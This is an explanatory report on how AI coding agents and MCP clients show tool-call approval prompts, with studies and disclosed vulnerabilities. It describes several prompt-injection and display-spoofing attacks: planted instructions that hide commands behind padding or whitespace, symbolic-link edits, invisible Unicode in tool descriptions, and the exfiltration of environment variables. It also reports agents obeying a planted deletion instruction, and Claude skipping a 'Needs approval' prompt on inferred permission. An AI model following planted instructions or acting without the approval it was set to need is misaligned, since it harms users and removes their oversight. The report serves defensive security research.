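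Gemini CLI, Continue (an assistant for code editors) and Zed (an editor with a built-in agent) all prompt before every ordinary MCP call by default. Yao and colleagues established this from each client's source code, but they recorded only whether a prompt appears, not which arguments it shows. All three clients would prompt before running `send_report`, but it is unclear how much of the email the user could read in the prompt.

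A fork may not keep the original client's approval behaviour. Qwen Code started as a copy of Gemini CLI, but its default mode replaces the approval prompt with a classifier.

At commit `51f63e4f`, a fresh installation of Cline runs ordinary MCP calls without prompting the user. A call to `send_report` therefore sends the email before the user has seen the recipient's address. This finding doesn't cover Cline's shell commands or file edits.

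A server could try to make up for this by asking the user directly, through an MCP request called elicitation. Cline doesn't pass these requests on by default. Yao and colleagues give the example of a database server whose tool for dropping a database asks for confirmation, but goes ahead if the client can't relay the question. If that server were connected to Cline, it would delete the database without anyone's approval.

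Gemini CLI, Continue and Zed don't relay such requests either, which causes the opposite problem with a stricter server. After the user approves the call in the client, the server sends its own confirmation request, gets no answer and refuses the call, because it can't detect that the user already agreed.

### Crush and OpenCode

Crush, a terminal agent from the company Charm, shows an approval dialog for MCP calls. When Yao and colleagues tested it with a server that deletes notes, the dialog appeared before any call reached the server, and cancelling it prevented the call. Crush makes an exception for five tools from Docker's MCP Gateway.

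Amolith's *feat(permissions): pretty-print MCP JSON* changed this dialog to print the arguments as formatted JSON, with each argument on its own line, so that users could read more of them. In `send_report`, the `cc` address would then appear directly under `to`, where a user is much more likely to notice it than in one unbroken string. The body would still be a single very long line.

In a non-interactive run, where nobody can answer a prompt, Crush approves calls automatically, while Codex CLI refused every deletion in the same researchers' test.

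OpenCode has a detailed approval dialog, but ordinary MCP calls don't trigger it by default. Version 1.19.5 deleted the test note without a prompt. The dialog matters for built-in tools that need approval, and for those OpenOxide describes a separate layout per tool:

- For a shell command, it contains a description and the full command text.
- For a file edit, it contains the path and a diff, side by side if the terminal is wider than 120 characters. Ctrl+F opens the diff in full screen.
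- For a web fetch, it contains the address.

OpenCode lets the user choose "Allow once", "Allow always" or "Reject". "Allow always" opens a second screen, which explains that the approval lasts until OpenCode restarts. For shell commands the approval covers a prefix such as `git checkout *`, but for most other tools it covers everything the tool does. It also applies to requests already waiting, so if five edits are queued and the user picks "Allow always" on the first, the other four proceed without review. Rejecting a request cancels everything else pending in that session.

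OpenCode shows the user the question "Continue after repeated failures" when the agent makes the same call three times with identical input. According to OpenOxide's reading of the code, the check compares tool names and inputs but ignores whether the calls failed, so an agent that had successfully sent the same email three times would also trigger the message.

### Aider

Aider, an older terminal assistant, asks its questions in plain text. It prints shell commands above the question "Run shell command(s)?". OpenOxide describes no length limit for these commands and no control for expanding them, so a long one would scroll.

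Pressing Enter without typing anything usually counts as yes. Aider's `--yes-always` option approves new files automatically but refuses shell commands.

In Aider, choosing "Don't ask again" refuses the command and automatically answers "no" if the same question about it comes up again that session. In Claude Code and Codex CLI, a similar option allows later commands. Someone who switches between these tools could easily choose it by mistake, though in Aider the mistake is harmless.

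Questions about files give less information than questions about commands. Before creating a file, or editing one that the user hasn't added to the chat, Aider shows the path but not the proposed text. OpenOxide's list of questions includes none for ordinary edits to files already in the chat or for MCP calls.

After running a command, Aider asks separately whether to add the output to the chat. Like response approval in VS Code's Local harness, this gives the user a chance to keep instructions planted in the output from reaching the model.

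### How an approval panel lost its command

In January 2026, Codex's VS Code extension and desktop app could show an empty approval panel. *Chore: add cmd related info to exec approval request* (Rao, 2026) documents the bug's cause and fix.

The user could easily reproduce the problem by adding a rule that required approval for the command `echo`, then asking Codex to run `echo "approval-test"`. The approval panel opened but was empty.

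Codex sends its interfaces several messages about each command. The first includes the command's text, and the second asks for approval. The extension and the app had started building the panel from the second message alone, which had no field for the command. That message had a field for a proposed "don't ask again" rule, so the interfaces displayed the rule instead.

This substitute often looked right because a proposed rule usually resembles the command, but Rao notes that the substitute could be incomplete. In the `echo` test, Codex had no rule to propose, so the field and the panel were both empty. The sample message in the report did contain the whole command in another field, which gave the reason for the request, but the panel evidently didn't display it.

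Rao's repair added 30 lines across four files so that the approval request could include the command, the folder it would run in, and a parsed version for easier display. None of those files contains the extension's or the app's display code, so the interfaces still had to show the text that the repair supplied. The new fields are optional, so a developer who builds another interface has to decide what to display when they are absent.

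The jp command-line client had a similar fault. The setting that controlled unattended runs also controlled whether jp printed some tools' arguments before asking for approval, so a user who changed it for unattended runs could also change what they saw when they were present to answer. Pull request 656 addressed this.

A partly filled panel is more dangerous than an empty one, because the user has no reason to be suspicious. *Approval only showing start of command*, a user report from the same month, describes this in Codex on macOS. The user asked Codex to run:

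```bash
. .venv/bin/activate && echo "I escalated permissions and then ran this"
```

The approval window displayed only the part before `&&`. After the user clicked "Approve once", both parts ran. The hidden part printed a sentence, but it could as easily have uploaded a file.

Rao's explanation could account for the prompt if Codex had proposed a rule for only the first part of the command. It doesn't explain why the record of the finished command had the same gap, so the two faults may be separate. OpenAI's automated support agent called the problem a known limitation and advised the user not to approve commands they couldn't see in full. No one in the thread reported a fix.

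*fix: Fix display create_commit tool params bug* corrected two simpler display bugs in the approval interface of GitLab's AI assistant. Command text overflowed its box, and the approval for creating a commit broke if the request lacked the list of changes. After the fix, the interface could handle requests without that list.

### `send_report` in the open-source clients

"Not stated" means neither the code changes nor the source readings cited above cover the point. Aider has no column because OpenOxide lists no MCP prompt for it.

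| | Codex CLI | Crush | Gemini CLI, Continue and Zed | Cline and OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version or commit | `c6fce1ca` for when it prompts; pull request 14769 for the display | `a945ccf9` for when it prompts; Amolith's undated change for the display | `7fe11fd5`, `5522c6f4` and `2e576537` | `51f63e4f` and 1.19.5 |
| Server name | Not stated; the question names the app for selected tools | Not stated | Not stated | No prompt by default |
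| Tool name | Not stated | Probably shown | Not stated | No prompt by default |
| Arguments | Three shown, two omitted | Formatted JSON | Not stated | No prompt by default |
| Long values, such as the body | Truncated before 133 characters, if shown at all | Not stated | Not stated | No prompt by default |
| Model-written text | The argument values; any added summary is not stated | The argument values; any added summary is not stated | Not stated | No prompt by default |
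| Editing before approval | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No prompt by default |
| Approval scope | One call, or later calls in the session (pull request 13936) | Not stated | Not stated | No prompt by default |

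## What cross-client studies found

In November 2025, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard tested seven clients for *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) and graded how much of a tool call each one let the user see. In later studies, researchers counted how many clients ask for approval and asked users what they read when asked to approve a call.

### How much of a call was visible in 2025

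The researchers registered tools with different numbers of parameters and with values of different lengths. They triggered calls, took screenshots of the approval dialogs, and checked whether every parameter was visible at once or only after scrolling. They also checked whether the dialogs cut values off. Each client then received one of three grades:

| Grade | Definition | Clients |
|---|---|---|
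| High | The dialog prominently displays all parameters and values, with clear formatting | Cline 3.34.0 |
| Partial | Some parameters are visible, but the user has to scroll and may miss key information | Claude Desktop 0.14.4 for Windows, Claude Code 2.0.25, Continue 1.2.10, Gemini CLI 0.9.0 |
| Low | The dialog hides or truncates parameters, or the user has to scroll a lot to reach them | Cursor 1.6.45, Langflow 1.7 |

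(Langflow is a visual builder for AI workflows.)

The three-step scale is too coarse to separate a client that cuts off the `cc` address of `send_report` from one that puts it behind an arrow. Both count as "low", although one click shows the address in the second client. Cursor may have received its grade because it puts arguments behind an arrow. In one attack test, the person using Cursor saw only a request to add two numbers, while the model passed the contents of private files in a third argument.

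The paper doesn't specify how many parameters the test tools had or how long the values were. A client that displays four short arguments perfectly but a 3,000-character body badly could therefore get the same "Partial" as a client that displays everything badly.

The researchers assigned the grades themselves, which they acknowledge as a possible source of bias. Their text isn't fully consistent with their table. The text lists users being unable to see all parameters before a tool runs as a common weakness, but Cline's "High" grade means that its users can see them all. All three researchers also worked on the study that described Claude Desktop's sideways scrolling, so that finding and the "Partial" grade shouldn't count as two independent results.

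GitHub Copilot wasn't in the test. Huang and colleagues expected it to be similar to Cline and Continue, but those two got different grades for visibility, so Copilot's grade is hard to infer from theirs.

All of these versions are more than a year old. Since then, Claude Code has made long dialogs scrollable, and Cursor stopped showing tool-call arguments but has probably restored them. The grades are best read as a baseline for late 2025.

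### Whether a prompt appears at all

In November 2026 Yao and colleagues found that most of the open-source clients they examined do not, by default, ask the user to confirm each tool call. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) had described the typical client as one that does.

They looked at 25 applications and 16 agent SDKs, the toolkits from which developers build their own clients:

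| Default for an ordinary MCP call | Applications | SDKs |
|---|---|---|
| The client asks the user | 7 | 0 |
| Tool annotations decide whether it asks | 1 (Codex CLI) | 0 |
| A classifier decides | 1 (Qwen Code) | 0 |
| No approval step | 16 | 16 |

The seven applications that ask for approval are VS Code, Gemini CLI, Zed, Crush, Continue, Kimi Code CLI and Jan. Even these don't always ask. VS Code, for example, skips the prompt for tools marked read-only and for sandboxed servers. The 16 applications without an approval step include Cline, OpenCode, Goose, LibreChat, Open WebUI and n8n.

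Twelve of the 16 SDKs offer an approval option or a hook that runs before each call, but developers have to choose to use either one. A developer who follows the minimal example in the documentation ends up with an application that runs tool calls without user approval.

An AI coding agent produced these results by tracing an ordinary MCP call through each client's source code, at a fixed commit and with fresh-installation settings. A second agent from a different vendor repeated the work for 20 of the 41 and reached the same outcome every time. The researchers also ran seven of the clients and SDKs against a harmless test server. The approval behaviour matched the source code in all seven, and the only mismatch concerned OpenCode's support for requests from the server.

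This method doesn't work for closed products, because their source code isn't available. The researchers coded seven of those from documentation, including Claude Desktop, Claude Code and Cursor, and kept them out of the main count. They did include them in a second calculation, which paired each application with a sample of destructive tools from the official MCP registry and asked whether anything would stop the call. With the 25 open-source applications, 60.7 percent of pairs had no approval step. Adding the seven closed products brought this down to 47.5 percent. If those seven had contributed no unapproved pairs at all, the figure would have been

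60.7 × 25 ÷ 32 ≈ 47.4 percent,

so the closed products look almost spotless. But this is how their vendors document them. Cursor's guide, for instance, still described the arrow while it was missing, and a study based on documentation can't detect a fault like that.

Without an approval step, an agent can carry out instructions planted in text it reads. Using four of the SDKs, the researchers asked an agent to list some notes and delete one. The list contained an instruction to delete another note as well. Four of the five low-cost models they tried deleted the extra note in 479 of 960 runs, and the fifth never did.

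Asking about more calls would close most of the gap but add many unnecessary prompts. If every client asked unless a tool's annotations marked it as read-only or non-destructive, the share of unapproved pairs would fall to 5.4 percent. But for the applications, the share of pairs in which the user must answer a prompt about a tool that looked risky but wasn't would rise from 32.5 to 82.6 percent, and the extra prompts help only if people keep reading them.

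### Cline's prompt is clear but off by default

Cline had the best visibility grade in 2025, but in 2026 it did not require approval for MCP calls by default. Its dialog might well have shown the `cc` address of `send_report` more clearly than the dialogs of the other six clients, but a user on the 2026 version's default settings would never see that dialog. Continue and Gemini CLI, which were graded "Partial", would still require approval before the call.

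The two findings are compatible. Huang and colleagues graded the dialogs they captured, while Yao and colleagues recorded whether a fresh installation displays one. Cline may have changed its default between the two studies, or the 2025 testers may have had approval switched on. Neither paper shows which explanation is correct, although the earlier one mentions that users can configure Cline's automatic approval.

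Cline ranks first among the seven clients for visibility but behind Continue and Gemini CLI for default approval, so a ranking based on either study alone would mislead. Cline users who want to see calls before they run should check the approval settings first.

### Why another study counted 37 percent

In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) identified 1,723 applications on GitHub that connect to MCP servers. Of the 1,714 they could classify, 638 (37.2 percent) have an approval step that blocks the call until the user answers.

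In the smaller study, 8 of the 25 applications (32 percent) have a rule-based approval step by default. The figures are close, but they measure different things.

- **What is in the sample.** The larger study took in any qualifying project with at least ten stars on GitHub. About a fifth of them are tools for building or testing AI systems, and another tenth manage MCP servers rather than serve end users. The smaller study deliberately picked popular projects.
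- **What counts as approval.** Majeed and colleagues looked for an approval step in the code. Yao and colleagues asked whether an ordinary call meets one under default settings.
- **How closely anyone read the code.** In the larger study, a language model classified each project from its README and up to 20 relevant files. Its labels were 96.5 percent accurate in a later check of 30 projects. The smaller study followed the call from start to finish.

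The desktop application 5ire illustrates the second difference. Majeed and colleagues give it as an example of a client that asks before each tool call and lets the user allow the call always, never or only once. Yao and colleagues list it as having no approval step by default. The step probably exists but is turned off in new installations, though the two teams may have examined different versions.

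The larger study also found that many developers let users enable tools in advance instead of showing an approval prompt. In 77.2 percent of the applications, the user can switch servers or tools on and off beforehand, and the model can freely call any tool that is on. With `send_report`, the user would decide once whether to enable the tool and would not approve each recipient. One application in five has neither this control nor an approval step.

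### Five commercial agents, tried by hand

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested closed products by using them. In late May and early June 2026, the researchers set up new accounts, connected the chatbots to a Gmail account made for the study, gave the desktop agents a folder, and assigned simple tasks such as drafting and sending an email. They repeated the tasks under each permission setting and then tried to revoke the permissions.

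| Agent | What the researchers observed |
|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | Asks, but sometimes skipped the prompt under "Needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork (a desktop agent for files) | Asks, but the user can't revoke a permission within a session |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Asked about every action that had a permission setting |
| ChatGPT, agent mode (controls a remote browser) | Has no permission settings for the browser |
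| Codex | Asks by default; automatic review is optional and covers the whole session |

Claude lets users set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected for creating email drafts, Claude created a draft without asking. The call was labelled `approvalRequired: false` in the browser's log. The researchers reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

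The researchers think a language model was silently reviewing calls. When they asked Claude why it hadn't waited, it said it had inferred permission from the request. That answer isn't strong evidence, because a model's account of its own behaviour can be wrong, and the researchers couldn't inspect the code. The log is much better evidence that the prompt was skipped than of why. A setting called "Needs approval" ought to produce a prompt, even though a draft is fairly harmless and the user had asked for one. The test used Claude in a browser, so Claude Desktop may behave differently.

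In Claude Cowork, the problem was the wording of the prompt. When the agent asked to delete files in a folder, the dialog implied that the permission would end when the user began a new task. New sessions did start without the permission, but the old session kept it, so the agent could still delete files if the user reopened that session weeks later.

The ChatGPT results may already be out of date. The researchers found no way to approve chat actions in advance, but OpenAI's help pages from late August describe ways to do this. OpenAI may have changed the product over the summer, or the options may have depended on the account.

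In agent mode, ChatGPT opened Gmail in its remote browser without asking, although chat mode required permission for the same access. Someone who used both modes could reasonably expect a prompt.

Michael and Roesner didn't measure how many arguments each prompt displays or where it truncates them, so their results can't be compared with the 2025 visibility grades.

### What users see and what they read

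For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others. Most interviewees used Claude Code, and several used GitHub Copilot or Codex.

People felt confident about what they could observe, such as changed files, logs and the reasoning an agent displays, but much less sure about the rest. In the survey, 73.0 percent said they fully understood what their agents did, but 62.6 percent also had doubts about whether agents did what they claimed. One interviewee stepped in whenever an agent reported a change without showing it. Another had approved an action and then watched the agent do something they didn't expect.

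The survey also asked 107 of the participants how they handle permission requests. They could choose more than one answer:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check the file that the request names | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

A quarter of these people, then, base much of their decision on the title or command line. In a client that shows the name `send_report` and collapses the arguments, they would look at the name, which is the same for every recipient.

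A third admitted that they had become less careful over time, and the researchers say the true share is probably higher. While 70.1 percent said they paid close attention to permissions, only 47.7 percent said they read the requests carefully. People may mean that they notice a request and think about its risk without reading all of it.

When asked what they wanted from their tools, 57.9 percent of survey respondents chose a lasting record of the agent's actions, and 45.8 percent wanted a clearer view of what it had accessed. In the 2025 client test, only Cline kept complete logs that users could open.

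A larger survey makes the problem of approving actions without reading them look worse. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers in August and September 2026 how often they approve seven types of action without close review. 64 percent of them answered "often" or "very often" for at least one type. The highest share for any single type was 36 percent, for access to the internet, external services or connected tools, which includes calls like `send_report`. The share for reading passwords and other sensitive files was 21 percent.

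Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 67 percent of other developers. A gap that small could easily be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were less careful with approvals, even after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents.

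Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve actions without scrutiny for four of the seven types, including destructive commands and reading sensitive files. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. If they are right, people should answer a prompt more carefully when it displays the actual arguments than when it displays a tool name. But their survey can't establish this, since careful people may be more likely to read diffs in the first place, and they leave the explanation as a hypothesis for later studies.

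Both surveys rely on self-reports from volunteers, and neither recorded what was on the screen when someone clicked "allow". Approving without close review can also be sensible, for instance when the agent runs the same test command for the tenth time.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) reports an October 2026 experiment that used 15 language models as approvers and no human subjects. The models caught 98 percent of bad calls when the approval card was built from the call itself, compared with 30 percent when they saw only the agent's description.

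### A check for any client

None of these studies can tell a reader what today's version of a particular client displays. A small test can, using a version of `send_report` that contains no email code. In Python, on a server built with the MCP library, the tool looks like this:

```python
@mcp.tool()
def send_report(to: str, cc: str, subject: str,
                attachment: str, body: str) -> str:
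    """Email a report."""
    return f"Nothing sent. Body: {len(body)} characters."
```

The tool has no annotations, so a client that relies on them has no reason to treat it as safe. The body should make any cut easy to locate. This line prints 3,000 characters in blocks of ten, and the number in each block is the position of its last character:

```python
print("".join(f"[{n:04d}]...." for n in range(10, 3001, 10)))
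```

The text begins with `[0010]....[0020]....` and its last block is `[3000]....`.

1. Connect the server to the client and leave the approval settings alone. Ask the model to call `send_report` with the two `example.com` addresses, a subject, a made-up file name and the numbered text, copied exactly.
2. If the tool runs without a prompt, the client doesn't ask about this call in its current mode. Switch to manual approval and try again.
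3. Before clicking or scrolling, write down which of the five fields are visible, and whether the prompt names the server. Look for `cc` in particular.
4. Find the last number visible in the body, and note whether an ellipsis or a "more" control follows it.
5. Scroll to the end, open every arrow and "details" link, and look for `[3000]`.
6. Approve the call once, without choosing any "always" option. The tool's reply gives the number of characters it received.

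| Where `[3000]` turns up | How the client treats the body |
|---|---|
| At once, or after scrolling | Shown in full |
| Only after a click or key press | Collapsed |
| Nowhere, but earlier numbers are visible | Truncated after the last visible number |
| Nowhere, and the prompt has only a sentence about the email | Summarized |
| Nowhere, and the prompt doesn't mention the body | Omitted |

If the reply gives a number other than 3,000, the model changed the text while copying it, and the test needs another run. The numbered text is one unbroken line, which is harder to display than an ordinary email, so a version with line breaks is also worth trying. It's best to record the client's version number and the date with the result, and to remove the test server afterwards.

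## Reported display vulnerabilities and their fixes

Cursor's missing arguments were an accident, but security researchers have also reported approval prompts that an outsider could deliberately make misleading, for example by planting a file in a code repository. Vendors fixed some of these prompts within weeks and declined to treat others as vulnerabilities.

Some of the reports led to a CVE number, which identifies an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws. Entries usually have a severity score of up to 10. Reports that a vendor rejects often get no CVE, so a missing number doesn't show that an approval prompt was safe.

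### Cursor's dialog for installing a server

Cursor can install an MCP server from a link that contains the command to start the server. Before installing, it shows a dialog asking the user to confirm. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54133* (2025), the dialog left out the command's arguments. If the user confirmed, the command ran on their machine with those arguments included.

Many MCP servers start through a general-purpose launcher such as `npx` or `python`, so the arguments determine which program runs. A dialog that shows only the launcher could look the same for a well-known server and a malicious one.

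CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-54133* gives the affected versions as "1.17 through 1.2". In ordinary version numbering, 1.17 comes after 1.2, so the first number is probably a mistake, and it's safest to treat everything before 1.3 as affected. The severity is also unclear, because CERT.hr lists a score of 9.6, while INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54133* (2025) lists only "medium" under a newer version of the scoring system.

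Cursor accepted the report and began displaying the arguments in version 1.3, but this only partly fixed the problem. Adversa AI's *The Cursor deeplink vulnerability* (2026) reported on 15 July 2026 that the dialog puts the arguments in a single-line text box, where a long value runs off the right-hand edge. Users can now scroll sideways to read the previously omitted arguments, much as they do in Claude Desktop.

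Adversa AI first saw this in version 3.4.20 on Windows 11. It repeated the test on the day of publication with 3.9.8, which it called the latest build. By then, Cursor users were reporting faults in 3.10.20 and 3.11.19, so the test may not have covered the newest version.

Cursor closed the report as a duplicate. Its staff agreed that the single-line box was the cause and said someone had first reported the problem on 27 April, 79 days before Adversa AI published. Adversa AI suggested any of three small changes to the dialog: wrapping the text, making long runs of whitespace visible, or adding a "show full command" control.

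### Edit prompts that named a symbolic link

A symbolic link is a file that redirects to another file, which may be outside the project. Writing to the link changes that other file. Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published on 8 July 2026, reported that a malicious repository could use such a link to make an edit to a sensitive file look like an edit to an ordinary project file.

Wiz tested six coding agents, but only three of them asked the user before writing:

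| Product | What the user saw | Version Wiz lists | Vendor's answer by 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A question naming the link, before the edit | 2.1.42 | Declined as outside its threat model |
| Cursor | A diff naming the link, before the edit | Before 3.0 | Fixed in 3.0, with CVE-2026-50549 |
| Google Antigravity | A permission dialog with the link's path, before the edit | 1.19.6 | Fixed on 22 May; CVE under consideration |
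| Amazon Q Developer | An "Undo" button, after the edit | Language server before 1.69.0 | Fixed on 27 May, with CVE-2026-12958 |
| Windsurf | Accept and reject buttons, after the edit | 1.9566 | Acknowledged on 23 June, then no update |
| Augment | No prompt | 0.754.3 | Acknowledged on 24 February, then no update |

(Google owns Wiz, as SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* notes, so Wiz was also judging its owner's product.)

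**Amazon.** AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes the flaw as a missing check on links that lead outside the workspace. Language server 1.69.0, which the Amazon Q plugins include and normally update automatically, fixes it. The flaw affects plugin versions before 2.20 for VS Code, 4.3 for JetBrains editors and 2.7.4 for Eclipse, and the Visual Studio toolkit before 1.94.0.0. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12958* (2026) lists scores of 8.5 and 7.8 under two versions of the scoring system. The AWS bulletin doesn't mention the "Undo" button, so it doesn't establish whether Amazon Q now asks before it writes.

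**Cursor.** The CVE describes a somewhat different fault from the one Wiz saw. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-50549 Detail*, Cursor checked the real path before a write, but if the check failed, it fell back to the original path and wrote without approval. Wiz describes a user who clicked "Accept" on a diff. Both could have happened. The CVE entry doesn't cover what the diff displays since the fix. Wiz's timeline puts the fix on 5 June, but Cursor had released version 3.6 by 29 May, so people on current versions probably had the fix earlier.

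Wiz submitted its report to Anthropic on 14 February, and Anthropic rejected it a day later. Wiz found that later versions, from 2.1.173, resolve links and warn the user before writing to a sensitive file. Anthropic told Wiz in July that this warning wasn't a response to the report, because it had shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February. But Wiz lists 2.1.42, a later version. The two accounts are consistent only if the early warning didn't cover the case Wiz tested.

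Wiz's screenshots also show that Claude Code's prompt to the user named only the link, even though the model's displayed reasoning had correctly identified the file behind it.

**Google, Windsurf and Augment.** Wiz reports Google's fix but doesn't describe the new dialog. There is nothing to assess yet for Windsurf or Augment. A better label wouldn't solve their problem, because the prompt appears after the write or not at all.

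### The same weakness in shell commands

A client can check the path that a file-edit tool gives it, but a shell command is harder to check. Adversa AI's *SymJack* (first published 26 May 2026) tested file-copying commands in six command-line agents. The prompts displayed each command accurately, but the destination was a link, so the copy overwrote the agent's own configuration. After a restart, the agent could start a program chosen by the attacker.

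Comparing prompts by how many arguments they display misses this problem, because the user could read every character of the command and still not know which file it would change. Similarly, a prompt can display `q3-report.pdf` in full in the `attachment` field of `send_report` without identifying the file that name leads to.

The vendors were less receptive than they had been to Wiz:

| Product and version tested | Vendor's answer |
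|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.128 | Out of scope |
| Gemini CLI 0.43.0 and Antigravity CLI 1.0.2 | Declined; the user would be attacking themselves |
| Cursor's command-line agent, build of 20 May 2026 | Closed as a duplicate of an earlier report on links |
| Codex CLI 0.133.0 | Declined as theoretical, since the user approves the copy |
| GitHub Copilot CLI 1.0.51 | No reply by 27 May |
| Grok Build 0.1.216 | No reply by 27 May |

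Copilot's command-line agent already warned about links that lead outside the project, but the warning didn't name the file at the other end.

Anthropic rejected the report but still changed Claude Code in version 2.1.129. Adversa AI says the new version displays the real destination, but its own before-and-after comparison shows the real path only in the warning for the user's global configuration file. The warning for a project's MCP configuration still named the link. For a private SSH key, the only hint of the destination was in a second answer, which offered to always allow access to the folder.

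Later releases show that this kind of check is hard to get right. Version 2.1.232 changed the permission rules for some symbolic links on Windows, and the next release withdrew that change until Anthropic could write a narrower one, according to NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.233*. The same notes mention ordinary Windows commands that had started to interrupt auto mode unnecessarily. For six months after the May fix, the path checks on `cp` and `mv`, the standard commands for copying and moving files, did not cover the same commands written with their full path, such as `/bin/cp`. Anthropic extended the checks to cover them on 9 November 2026.

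### Misleading text in Claude Code and Copilot Chat

The symbolic-link reports concern names that are accurate but incomplete. In 2025 the security company Checkmarx studied approval prompts whose text an attacker could influence directly. Security Boulevard's *Checkmarx Surfaces Lies-in-the-Middle Attack to Compromise AI Tools* (2025) covered the first findings that September, and Checkmarx's *Turning AI Safeguards Into Weapons with HITL Dialog Forging* added further findings on Claude Code and new ones on Copilot Chat.

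In Checkmarx's tests of Claude Code, planted instructions could make the model surround a harmful command with so much harmless text that the user saw only the harmless part. The instructions could also influence the one-line description, since the model writes it. Approving the command would run all of it, including the part outside the visible area. Checkmarx doesn't list the versions it tested.

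Checkmarx sent Anthropic two reports, on 27 and 28 August 2025. Anthropic classified both as "Informative", meaning that it had read them but considered them outside its threat model. It announced no fix. A later change by Anthropic partly helps. Since April 2026, users have been able to scroll a dialog that is too tall for the terminal, so a suspicious user can find the hidden part. However, users have no reason to scroll if the prompt already looks complete.

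The Copilot Chat finding is weaker. The prompt displayed the proposed command correctly in a code block until the user answered, and formatting codes in the command changed how it looked only afterward. Checkmarx acknowledges that this adds no risk in itself, but worries that another agent might apply the formatting before the user decides, which would let an attacker build a convincing fake prompt inside the real one.

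Microsoft received the report on 15 October 2025 and closed it without a fix on 4 November. It gave three reasons:

- The behaviour required several actions that users don't take by default.
- It didn't reproduce reliably in different environments.
- The product already displayed warnings.

Microsoft also argued that users are expected to review and trust the code they choose to run, but it passed the observation to its engineers.

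Microsoft's refusal is easier to defend than Anthropic's because the Copilot prompt, unlike the Claude Code prompt, was accurate when the user had to decide.

Checkmarx advises developers to limit the length of prompts and to have the client derive descriptions from the finished prompt. It also suggests a separate check on each prompt before the user sees it, but warns that a language model doing the checking would also be open to planted instructions.

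### Gemini CLI's hidden commands

The security company Tracebit found the Gemini CLI flaw within two days of the product's release on 25 June 2025. The flaw was partly in how Gemini CLI applied a user's approval to later commands. When a user allowed a harmless command for the rest of the session, Gemini CLI compared later commands with the allowed one too loosely, so a harmful command could run alongside it without a new prompt.

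Gemini CLI printed the commands it ran automatically, but a large block of whitespace in a command could push the rest of it off the screen, so the user might never learn that anything else had run. Tracebit's demonstration sent the user's environment variables, which often contain passwords and access keys, to another machine.

The flaw affected versions before 0.1.14 in their default configuration. Google first rated the report S4, a low severity, and raised it to S1 nearly four weeks later. It released the fix two days after that, on 25 July. Google also told Tracebit that its security model relies on sandboxing and that users without a sandbox see a permanent red warning. Tracebit confirms the warning but notes that running without a sandbox was the default.

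Gemini CLI version 0.1.14 fixed both the display and the comparison that determines whether a command needs approval. When Tracebit tried the same attack again, the harmful command was clearly visible, and Gemini CLI asked for approval of the additional programs in it. The stricter comparison matters more here because, with better display alone, users would have learned of the theft only after it happened.

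The fix worked in that retest, but Adversa AI found that the prompt in version 0.43.0 could still mislead users about symbolic links. Tracebit also checked Codex and Claude and found no sign of the same flaw.

### Characters that a prompt doesn't display

Some characters are invisible, and others take up enough space to push text out of view. On 6 August 2026, Claude Code 2.1.223 fixed a bug that let tabs or invisible Unicode characters hide parts of a shell command from the approval dialog. If the user approved the command, the hidden parts would also have run. Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.223 Major Updates*, considers the release's security fixes more important for teams that rely on the dialog to decide whether to allow a command.

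Ishikawa's list of changes omits the first affected version, any CVE, and whether the dialog now marks such characters, removes them or refuses the command. There is no published retest. The same release fixed a related flaw in which parts of a command could escape the permission checks. That flaw is in a sense worse, because the client's checks, as well as the user's decision, were then based on incomplete text.

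Tool descriptions have a similar weakness. In *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, Rashidi (2026) studied 128 Unicode code points that ordinary fonts don't display. A malicious server can write instructions in these characters, and the client passes them on to the model unchanged.

Rashidi tried eight ways to plant instructions through an MCP server. All eight reached the text that a client would give the model, and four got past a simple keyword filter. Only the invisible characters were also missing from the approval view. The results were the same with three server libraries.

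This evidence has a large gap because the approval view was a simulation that strips invisible characters, so it was bound to hide them. Rashidi didn't test Claude Desktop, Cursor or any other named client, and didn't measure whether a model would follow the instructions. The study shows that MCP allows the displayed text to differ from the text the model receives. It is still unknown how many clients have the problem, and there is no vendor response or fix to report.

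Rashidi proposes that the approval view match the text the model reads exactly. The client would either print a visible marker for each invisible character, such as `<U+200B>` for a zero-width space, or refuse to display the description until someone has cleaned it up. A small drawback is that markers would clutter some legitimate text, since some emoji and some languages, including Persian, use invisible characters.

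### The argument about trust

Most of the refusals rest on one argument. Claude Code asks users to confirm that they trust a folder before a session starts. Anthropic told Wiz that a malicious link in the folder is outside the threat model because the user decided both to trust the folder and to approve the edit. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI gave similar answers.

This argument has some merit, because an attacker doesn't need a misleading prompt if a user trusts a malicious repository and lets an agent run its build script. SecurityWeek's *‘SymJack’ Attack Turns AI Coding Agents Into Supply Chain Attack Delivery Systems* likewise says the problem isn't a bug in the agents, which follow the instructions they get.

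The researchers reply that consent has value only if the user has accurate information. Wiz calls consent to a misleading prompt "formally present but substantively empty". Adversa AI makes the same point about OpenAI, which closed the report on the grounds that the user approves the copy command. Anthropic excludes symbolic links from its reward programme. Adversa AI disputes this exclusion, which it reads as meant for shortcuts that developers set up themselves.

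On the whole, the researchers have the better argument when a write changes a file outside the trusted folder, because the user agreed to trust only that folder. If trusting the folder were enough, the client wouldn't need to prompt for approval of individual edits.

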